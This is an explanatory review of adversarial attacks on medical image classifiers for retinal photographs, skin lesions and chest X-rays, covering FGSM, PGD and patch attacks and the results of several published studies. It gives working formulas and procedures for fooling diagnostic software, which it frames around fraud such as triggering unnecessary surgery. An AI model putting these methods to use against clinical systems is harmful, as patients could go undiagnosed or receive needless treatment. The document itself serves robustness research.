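# Adversarial attacks on AI systems that read retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays

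## The three applications and how an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true content has not changed. In medical imaging, the input is a photograph or scan, and the alteration is usually a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixel values that the attacker computes from the model itself or a similar one. The attacker aims for an image that a doctor would read exactly as before but that the model classifies differently, often with high confidence.

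Much of the research on adversarial attacks in medicine uses the same three applications: diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, melanoma in magnified pictures of the skin, and collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, successfully attacked a classifier for each. They chose these tasks because public data existed for them and they were among the most visible successes of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in medicine. Later groups, including Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the same three applications.

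### What each classifier decides

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. Fundoscopy photographs the retina through the pupil, and clinicians grade the disease in these images as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, when fragile new vessels grow). Finlayson and colleagues' classifier predicts only whether the retinopathy is referable, meaning grade 2 or worse. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, but the rest usually get no follow-up until their next screening, so a false negative can leave a treatable eye untreated for a long time.

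The retinal images come from a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and the screening platform EyePACS supplied them. TensorFlow's *diabetic retinopathy detection*, a catalogue entry for the dataset, lists 35,126 training, 10,906 validation and 42,670 test images. According to the description on Hugging Face, a clinician graded each image, and the cameras differed, so some pictures show the retina inverted relative to others. Finlayson and colleagues merged the competition's training and test sets, reduced the five grades to two classes and split the data by patient, so that images of a person's two eyes stayed in the same set.

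The skin task is to distinguish melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells, from benign moles. Its images come from dermoscopy, magnified photography that removes reflections from the skin's surface. A doctor will normally cut out a lesion classified as melanoma and send it to a pathologist, but a melanoma misclassified as benign is left in place and can spread.

The skin images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a growing collection of datasets. One well-known dataset, described by Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, contains 10,015 images from different populations and equipment. The evidence behind the labels varies in strength. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* explains that some diagnoses come from surgery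 and pathology, and others from a panel's decision or from follow-up. The 2020 ISIC set is larger, with 33,126 images, but *DSCC_Net*, which used part of it for training, reports fewer than 600 melanomas, all confirmed under the microscope. Two studies that both report using "ISIC" may therefore have used different images. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that the archive's challenge sets differ in size, mix of classes and how experts annotated them.

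A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A large one is an emergency, and doctors treat it by putting a drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The classifier labels each X-ray "pneumothorax" or "no finding".

The chest X-rays come from ChestX-ray14, a dataset that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health. It holds 112,120 frontal X-rays, of which 5,298 carry the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) label and 60,412 carry none of the 14 disease labels. The classifier only has to tell these two groups apart. This is easier than the task a hospital faces, because it leaves out the remaining 46,000 or so X-rays, which show pneumonia, fluid, masses and so on without a pneumothorax.

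Wang and colleagues labelled these X-rays using software that searched the written radiology reports for disease names, rather than having a radiologist label each image. Hand-written grammatical rules then removed negated or uncertain mentions. For example, the rules have to treat "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" as ruling out all three conditions. To check the method, two annotators marked up 900 reports by hand. Of the reports the software had labelled as pneumothorax, 94.3% did describe one, and the software found 98.8% of the reports that described one. On OpenI, an outside collection with very few pneumothorax cases, the figures were 80% and 57.1%.

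All of this measures agreement with the report, not with the image. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 X-rays for each label and accepted 90% of the pneumothorax labels, a high rate for this dataset (for emphysema it was 14%). But about 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a chest drain, often with no other sign of a collapsed lung, presumably because the treatment had worked. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right, though this figure is rough because it would be based on around ten images.

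In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, however, the text-mined labels agreed with a consensus of three radiologists on about 97% of 1,344 X-rays from the same source. That comparison covered only whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, so both results can be true. The worry about drains seems well founded for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, and found that it did poorly on collapsed lungs without a drain and notably better on those with one. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), annotators have since marked the drains by hand in 3,709 of the dataset's pneumothorax images, so researchers can now test directly whether a classifier relies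 on them.

Some of the labels are wrong, which affects what a successful attack means. The model's answer is judged wrong when it differs from the label, so an answer judged wrong after an attack may be correct. Label errors don't make an attack harder to compute.

### Clinical use in 2026

Software for two of these tasks is in routine use, with different amounts of human checking. Retinal screening is the closest to running without a clinician. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first algorithm that could make a diagnosis from images without a clinician's input, for diabetic retinopathy. By September 2026, the trials in AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) covered a fully autonomous system on both portable and tabletop cameras. The company says the system needs one image per eye. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving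 eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, describes a study in which people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up. According to *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), the obstacles that clinics report are cost, difficult set-up and the time that an understaffed clinic needs to take the pictures.

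Chest X-ray software mostly prioritises images and points out possible abnormalities, and a radiologist still reads the film. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a newly cleared product that marks suspected abnormalities on the image, including pneumothorax (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The same month, the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to a separate triage program that flags suspected lung collapse (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale. In Thailand, more than 610 hospitals use a system from Siriraj Hospital and the company Perceptra to screen and prioritise chest X-rays, and the system is not meant to replace staff (posttoday, 2026, *ศิริราชดัน AI อ่านเอกซเรย์ ขยายใช้แล้ว 610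 โรงพยาบาลทั่วไทย*).

If no person looks at a retinal photograph before the result goes out, a wrong answer caused by an attack goes out uncorrected. A wrong answer from a triage program moves an X-ray down the queue, but a radiologist will still eventually read it.

### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier of this kind is a very long formula. Finlayson and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million adjustable numbers, called weights. They started with a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on the medical images. Such a network commonly takes in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and returns a probability for each class.

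The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model's answer is, where x is the image, y its true label and θ the model's weights. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. If a photograph shows referable retinopathy and the model assigns "referable" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. The loss rises to 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 4.61 at 0.01.

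The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, is a list with one number for every pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Developers use the same calculus to train the network, but they change the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the whole list in one pass through the network, so it takes very little computation.

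The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attacker may change any pixel value, which rules out simply painting over the picture. What a given ε means depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled an ImageNet network with an ε of 0.007, which was also a single 8-bit step because the network stored its pixels on a different scale. By Oakden-Rayner's account, the hospital originals of X-rays have 3,000 to 4,000 grey levels and the public copies about 255, so one step in the public file covers a dozen or more levels of the original, if the conversion spread them evenly.

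The budget limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many values can change. The simplest attack changes all 150,528.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. With x′ for the altered image, the formula is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient and discards its size. The attacker then changes every pixel value by the full allowance, ε, in a single step, adding ε where raising the value would increase the loss and subtracting ε where lowering it would.

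Why should such faint changes matter? Goodfellow and colleagues' answer starts from the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds everything up into a score and converts the score into a probability. Suppose it has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs and every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. The model gives a healthy patient's image a probability of disease of 0.20, which corresponds to a score of −1.39. Now move every input by 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, about two and a half grey levels out of 255, always in the direction that raises the score:

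150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

The score rises from −1.39 to about 0.12, and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.53. The answer changes from healthy to diseased, although each input added only 0.00001 to the score.

Changes of the same size in random directions barely affect the score. Half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The typical shift is √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.004, and the probability stays at 0.20. The deliberate pattern shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as equally faint random noise. Its effect also grows with resolution. At 112 × 112 pixels, with weights of the same size, the deliberate shift would be 0.38 and the probability would only reach 0.27.

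For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Real networks are not linear, so the example only gives an intuition for how small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, since designers build them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper's method computes exactly where the kinks fall along a line between two images. If the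 linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would sit on the same piece. They did not, and the path in the FGSM direction crossed more kinks than a path in a random direction. The linear explanation of why FGSM works is therefore at best incomplete. A further question is whether classifiers of medical images are unusually sensitive, as Ma and colleagues found.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

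If the network bends, a gradient that the attacker computed at the original image goes stale as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and computing a fresh gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. With xᵗ for the image after t steps, the formula is:

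xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

In each step, the attacker feeds the current version of the image through the network and computes the loss against the true label. The attacker then uses backpropagation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and changes each value by α in that direction. If a value now differs from its original by more than ε, the attacker moves it back so that it differs by exactly ε.

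Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.500, the budget is 0.010 and the step is 0.004, all on the 0 to 1 scale. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 0.504 and then to 0.508. The third step would take it to 0.512, but the projection returns it to 0.510. If the gradient then changes sign because thousands of other pixels have changed, the value drops to 0.506. FGSM cannot make that correction. Ma and colleagues also describe a random start, in which the attacker shifts every value by a random amount within the budget before the first step.

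In their PGD formula, Finlayson and colleagues use ε for the step size, which Ma and colleagues call α. A reader who takes this ε for the total budget will misjudge how much the image may change.

PGD is considered a strong test because of experiments outside medicine, on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence for this is good, but some other method could still find an image with a higher loss.

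Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker tries to cause any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, so they replace the true label with the desired one and change the pixels to lower the loss. The two attacks differ when there are five retinopathy grades, but they are equivalent when there are only two classes, because only one wrong answer is possible.

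### Access to the model

The gradient depends on the model's weights, so the first question about any attack is whether the attacker has them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can run FGSM or PGD directly on the target. Researchers in a laboratory can do this, as can anyone who has downloaded a published model.

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights. The attacker can train a surrogate, a separate model for the same task, and compute a perturbation that fools it. The attack works if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Mądry and colleagues describe such an attacker as perhaps knowing the network's rough design and training data. In medical imaging, this information is often public because many groups start from the same few pretrained networks. Alternatively, the attacker can send chosen images to the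 target and use its outputs to develop the perturbation, without access to its gradients.

White-box results are close to a worst case. They help show whether a model can withstand an attack at all, but they overstate what an outsider could do to a commercial product whose weights stay on the company's servers.

### AUROC

Studies often report the damage from an attack as a fall in accuracy, but accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. On the 2020 ISIC set, a program that called every lesion benign would be right about 98% of the time but miss every melanoma.

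The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three diseased images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues' own ResNet-50 reached about 0.80 for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, where the comparison images included every other disease.

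An attack can push the AUROC below 0.5, which no amount of random damage would do. At 0, every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one. To reach 0, an attacker must know the true labels and alter the whole test set, lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones. An AUROC of 0 therefore measures how completely the attacker can control the model's scores when every image is under attack. If someone tampered with only a handful of a clinic's files, the AUROC would hardly change.

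## The 2018 experiment on all three applications

Finlayson, Chung, Kohane and Beam trained a classifier for each application and attacked it in two ways. They used PGD to compute a separate faint perturbation for every image, and they used an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that an attacker computes once and can place on many images. They tried both attacks on the network they had used to compute them (white-box) and on a second network they had trained separately (black-box). They had fraud in mind, such as a doctor getting an insurer's software to approve unnecessary surgery.

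### The classifiers

The researchers used about 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, according to the notes to *adversarial medicine*, the repository that holds the experiment's code. The published results cover only ResNet-50 networks, but the notes report nearly identical results with another design, Inception. They also warn of "some big problems in these datasets" and recommend the models only as proofs of concept.

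On unaltered images, the classifiers were right 91.0% of the time for retinal photographs, 94.9% for chest X-rays and 87.6% for skin images. About 92% of the X-rays in the two groups the classifier has to separate have no finding, so a program that always output "no finding" would be almost as accurate on a test set with the same mix. The AUROC of 0.937 is better evidence than the accuracy that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs.

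### The PGD attack and its pixel scale

The PGD attack took 20 steps with a budget of ε = 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a change of up to 5.1 grey levels out of 255. If they run from −1 to 1, the limit is 2.55 levels, because the same 255 levels cover a range twice as wide.

The code suggests that the smaller figure is correct. In *craft_attack_patch.py*, the script for the patch attack, pixel values stay between −1 and 1, and a display function converts them to ordinary grey levels by adding 1 and multiplying by 127.5. The documentation of the *attacks module* in CleverHans, the software library that the project relies on, defines ε as the greatest distortion relative to the original input, so ε is in the units of the images that the network receives. If the PGD script uses the same scale as the patch script, the budget is 0.02 × 127.5 = 2.55 grey levels, or 0.01 on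 a 0 to 1 scale. Both scripts load the same model file by default, and it would be odd to feed the same network images on two different scales.

### How a patch works on many images

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch attack on everyday photographs in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they put a printed sticker on a table and photographed the scene, a well-known ImageNet network classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. In this attack, the attacker can set the pixels under the patch to any value, without trying to keep the change faint, but leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

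The attacker looks for the patch p that solves:

p̂ = argmaxₚ E₍ₓ,ₗ,ₜ₎ [ log Pr( y_target | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here A is the operation that pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. Pr is the probability that the network then assigns to the attacker's chosen answer, y_target. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, so the best patch is the one that works best on average. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) classes this approach as a variant of "expectation over transformation", a general way to keep an attack working despite changes of angle, size and position.

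Finlayson and colleagues' script starts with a blank patch and takes eight training images at a time. It pastes the patch onto each image at a random position, at a random size between 10% and 100% of the image's width, and rotated by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. It then computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the patch's pixels and uses it to change the patch so that the target diagnosis becomes more probable. The script repeats this with new images and random placements until it has gone through the training set, usually more than once.

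The averaging makes the patch general. Suppose one detail of the pattern raises the melanoma score by 3 on a particular mole, because it lines up with the mole's edge, but lowers the score by 1 on each of the other seven images. Its average effect is (3 − 7)/8 = −0.5, so the next update weakens it. A detail that raises the score by 1 on all eight images has an average effect of +1, so the update strengthens it. Averaging over position and rotation works the same way, so a detail that helps only in the top left corner, or only when upright, has little average effect. The final patch therefore depends little on any one image, and the attacker can use it on patients whose images were not used to compute it.

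The researchers tested the patch at a scale of 0.4, which makes it a disc with a diameter of 40% of the image's width. It covers about an eighth of the picture (π × 0.2² ≈ 0.126) and is clearly visible.

The researchers computed two patches per application, one for each diagnosis, and placed each only on images with the opposite label. If an attacker instead fixed a single "diseased" patch to a camera, the classifier would label every patient diseased and would still be right about those who had the disease. Accuracy falls to zero only if the attacker knows the correct diagnosis for each image and picks the patch for the opposite one.

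### Results

As a control, Finlayson and colleagues also tested "natural" patches, which contain ordinary image content instead of a computed pattern. The table gives their full results. Confidence is the average probability that the network assigned to its answer, whether right or wrong.

| Images | Accuracy: retina | Chest X-ray | Skin | AUROC: retina | Chest X-ray | Skin | Confidence: retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
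|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.858 | 90.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 90.9% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% | 0.828 | 0.539 | 0.482 | 80.8% | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
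| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 97.6% |

In the white-box PGD test, the classifiers got every image wrong in all three applications. PGD uses any steps left after the answer changes to keep lowering the probability of the true class, which averaged less than 0.05% by the end. The diseased images then had disease probabilities near 0 and the healthy ones near 1, so every diseased image ranked below every healthy one and the AUROC was 0.000.

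The network computes a score for each class and converts the gap between the scores into a probability. The attack widens that gap, so confidence can reach 100.0% even if the altered image contains no strong signs of the wrong diagnosis. The attacked images got higher confidence than the genuine ones, which averaged between 90.4% and 96.1%. A clinic that accepted confident answers and sent doubtful ones to a doctor would have accepted the attacked images more readily. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) centre their warning on this danger, describing systems that "confidently arrive at manifestly wrong conclusions".

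#### What the natural patches rule out

Most of the accuracy lost in the patch attacks was due to the computed pattern. A disc covering an eighth of a retinal photograph could also cause errors by hiding the disease or because it is unusual, but a natural patch should then do about as much damage as a computed one. Natural patches lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on retinal images, 2.8 on X-rays and 20.1 on skin images, while the white-box patches lowered it to 0.3% or less.

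But natural patches still impaired the classifiers. The X-ray result is the most likely to mislead, because accuracy stayed at 92.1% while the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing. This was possible only because healthy X-rays greatly outnumber those showing collapsed lungs. The classifier could answer "no finding" nearly every time and be right about 92% of the time, even though its scores hardly separated the two groups. On the skin images the AUROC was 0.482, also no better than guessing. If the researchers gave diseased and healthy images different natural patches, as they did with the computed ones, even a small effect from each patch would push the two groups' scores closer together and lower the AUROC.

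#### Why the black-box results differ

The black-box PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The amount of training data may explain these differences. Two networks trained on more examples may become more alike, so a perturbation transfers more easily between them. The retinal set was the largest, with about 88,700 images, and the skin set was probably the smallest. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it is a guess, because there are only three applications and they also differ in colour, subject and mix of classes.

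The patch results suggest that the skin classifier was not simply harder to attack from outside. Black-box patches cut its accuracy to 1.37%, the lowest of the three classifiers under that attack, and transferred better than the faint perturbations did. On retinal images, the faint perturbations transferred slightly better, reducing accuracy to 0.01%, compared with 3.9% for the patches. A patch can use the full range of pixel values and has to work on thousands of images, so it may depend less on the quirks of the network used to compute it.

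The skin figures also show that the attacked classifier was more accurate on one diagnosis than on the other. If it had been right on 37.9% of both the melanomas and the benign moles, the AUROC would have been at least 0.144. This is because a correctly classified melanoma has a melanoma probability above 50% and a correctly classified mole has one below 50%, so the melanoma would rank higher in at least 0.379 × 0.379, or 14.4%, of all melanoma-mole pairs. The reported AUROC was 0.071, so the two accuracies must have differed. The same is true of the X-ray figures, where the minimum would have been 0.023 and the reported AUROC was 0.014. A clinic therefore cannot work out from the accuracy alone how many melanomas an attack like this would hide, or how many healthy people it would send to surgery.

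### Limits of the experiment

Finlayson and colleagues attacked only networks they had built themselves, not clinical products. They argued that their models represented the state of the art and that some deployed systems used the same architectures. That makes it plausible that products would fail in a similar way. But a product may also compress its images, reject poor-quality ones or combine several networks, and the experiment included none of these steps.

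The black-box test also made the attacker's task easier. In the patch script, the second network has the same architecture as the first but different weights. The repository's notes describe one split per dataset, so both networks presumably learned from the same training images. An outsider attacking a hospital's software would have to guess the architecture, the pretraining and the data, and attacks often transfer less well when the guess is wrong.

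The researchers made all the changes digitally, altering pixel values directly and pasting the patches on with software. They did not print a patch or photograph an altered image through a retinal camera. They described the PGD changes as minimally visible, but this was their own judgement, and they did not test whether clinicians or anyone else could see the perturbations.

### Random noise as a control: Paschali and colleagues

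Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, included a control to test whether any faint disturbance would do as much damage as an adversarial one. Their paper appeared in the same month as Finlayson and colleagues', but its purpose was to compare networks using adversarial examples. They reasoned that two models with the same accuracy on clean images may behave very differently on hard ones.

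The skin images came from Dermofit, a library of 1,300 images in ten classes, with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. The researchers used half for training and half for testing, split by patient. They pretrained three networks on ImageNet, the very deep Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 and the compact MobileNet. All the attacks were black-box, so the researchers computed the adversarial images on models trained independently of the ones they attacked. Besides FGSM, they used DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest wrong class, and a saliency map attack, which changes only the pixels that most affect the classification.

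For comparison, the researchers added random noise to the same images. They used a standard index of structural similarity, on which 1 means identical, to match the noise's strength to that of the attacks. Both kinds of altered image scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The table shows accuracy on each kind of image, averaged over the models used to compute the attacks.

| Network | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | DeepFool and saliency map |
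|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 71% | 69% | 52% | 70% |
| Inception-v4 | 81% | 76% | 43% | 73% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 65% | 27% | 71% |

FGSM did far more damage than noise on all three networks, which supports the claim that the direction of the change matters and not just its size. The other two attacks did less harm than noise on MobileNet and about the same on Inception-v3. DeepFool probably did less harm than FGSM because it looks for the smallest change that fools the model it was computed on, and a change that only just fools one network is less likely to fool another. Paschali and colleagues averaged all the attacks and reported falls of roughly 7, 18 and 24 percentage points for the three networks. These averages obscure that most of the fall comes from FGSM.

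Their main argument still holds. Inception-v4 and MobileNet were almost equally accurate on clean images, but MobileNet did much worse under both noise and FGSM. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

A similar gap appeared with brain MRI scans, on which the networks outline the structures of the brain. The Dice score measures how well their outlines match an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. U-Net and DenseNet both scored 0.86 on clean scans. Under attack, U-Net fell to 0.45 and DenseNet only to 0.67. With noise of matched strength, they scored 0.76 and 0.85. The dataset had only 27 scans, so the ranking of the networks is less certain than the finding that the attacks worked.

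### Ten attacks on chest X-rays: Taghanaki and colleagues

Finlayson and colleagues' surrogate had the same architecture as its target. In July 2018, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh tested whether attacks transferred between two different architectures, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained both networks from scratch to separate X-rays with any of ChestX-ray14's 14 disease labels from those with none. This is harder than detecting collapsed lungs, and the networks were only 70% and 73% accurate on clean images, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77.

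The test set had 200 images, 93 with disease and 107 without, so a reported accuracy of 70% could easily be six points off in either direction. The researchers also chose their images at random and did not mention splitting them by patient. The dataset has an average of between three and four X-rays for each of its 30,805 patients, so some patients probably appeared in both the training and the test images, which tends to inflate accuracy on unaltered images.

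Five of their ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, used gradients. In the white-box tests, these five reduced accuracy from at least 70% to 0 or 1%. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box result on chest X-rays therefore did not depend on PGD, ResNet-50 or pretraining.

The attacks without gradients did worse, or succeeded only by visibly degrading the image. An attack that changes a single pixel failed on all 200 images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that it needs colour, since one pixel of a grey image offers little to change. They call the attacks without gradients almost unsuccessful, but in their results Gaussian blur cut accuracy to between 3% and 6%. The software increases the blur until the model's answer changes, and most of the blurred images were easy to spot with the naked eye.

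When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues computed the gradient attacks on one network and tried them on the other, accuracy fell only to between 43% and 53% and the AUROC to between 0.40 and 0.52, roughly the level of guessing. In Finlayson and colleagues' black-box test on X-rays, accuracy was 15.1% and the AUROC 0.014, so the attack almost completely reversed the model's ranking of the images. The difference in architecture may explain this gap, but so may the size of the perturbations. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network, while Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD to increase the model's error as much as their limit on perturbation size allowed.

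Changing how the networks shrink images helped a little. At some stages, these networks keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the image (max-pooling). Using the average instead raised accuracy under the same black-box attacks to between 51% and 59%, but the white-box gradient attacks still reduced it to zero.

Searching for the smallest change also kept confidence low. After a successful attack on a diseased image, the networks' confidence in the wrong answer was only about 50% to 55%, compared with the 100.0% that Finlayson and colleagues reported. The AUROC still fell to 0.00 in almost every white-box gradient attack, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It reaches 0.00 even if every diseased image scores just below 50% and every healthy one just above. An attacker who wants extreme confidence can keep changing the image after the answer has flipped.

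## How small a change is enough, and what the measurements hide

Finlayson and colleagues used a single PGD budget, and every white-box attack succeeded, so their results don't show how much fainter the changes could have been and still worked. Ma and colleagues attacked the same three applications with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, their strongest attacks already succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

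### Four attacks at tiny budgets

Ma and colleagues also started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Their three attacks, all white-box and untargeted, were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM). PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. BIM took 40 steps, each a fortieth of ε, with no random start. Its steps add up to exactly ε, so BIM changes a pixel by the full ε only if the gradient there keeps the same sign at every step.

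The fourth attack, CW, takes its name from its inventors, Carlini and Wagner. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with the gap between two of the network's raw scores:

f(x) = max( z_true − z_rival, −κ )

Here z_true is the score of the correct class and z_rival is the highest score among the other classes. The attacker changes the image to lower f. The model is right while f is positive and wrong when it is negative. Once z_rival exceeds z_true by κ, f stops falling, so κ sets how confident the wrong answer becomes.

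The table gives accuracy at a budget of 1/255.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

Attacks that recompute the gradient at each step lower the skin classifier's performance along with that of the other two, although it looks fairly resistant in the FGSM row. Researchers who tested only with FGSM would therefore have ranked the three classifiers wrongly.

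Ma and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1 but did not say whether their budget of 1/255 is on that scale. It equals half a grey level if so, or a whole level if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Finlayson and colleagues probably allowed 2.55 levels, about two and a half to five times as much.

Budgets below one level are hard for a real attacker to use. If the attacker changes a pixel from 120 to 120.3, saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds it back to 120. The change survives only inside the software or in a file format with finer levels, such as the original X-ray files in hospitals. Someone who can alter those files also has little reason to stop at a third of a level. The smallest successful budget is mainly useful to developers as a measure of how close the model's answers are to flipping.

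### More diagnoses to choose from

Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray classifiers with three classes (adding "mass") and four (adding "nodule"). At 1/255, BIM, PGD and CW reduced all of them to 0.00%, so the differences are visible only at 0.3/255:

| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
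| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| CW | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that models with more classes are more vulnerable, and their results support this except for the CW attack on three classes. Each added class gives an untargeted attack another wrong answer to reach, but the added errors may matter less. A nodule and a mass are both rounded spots in the lung, and radiologists call those larger than 3 cm masses. In this measurement, an attack that turns one into the other counts as much as one that hides a collapsed lung.

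### Are medical models easier to attack than everyday-photo models?

Ma and colleagues say medical images are "much easier" to attack than ordinary images. They cite attacks on medical images that succeed with changes below 1/255, while attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, often need changes above 8/255. They take the second figure from a 2017 paper by Kurakin and colleagues.

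That comparison is unfair because the 8/255 figure is for targeted attacks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a terrier succeeds if the model labels it as a very similar breed, while a targeted attack may have to make the model label it "teapot". With two classes, an attack has only one boundary to cross, so the figures compare an easy goal on medical images with a hard goal on everyday ones.

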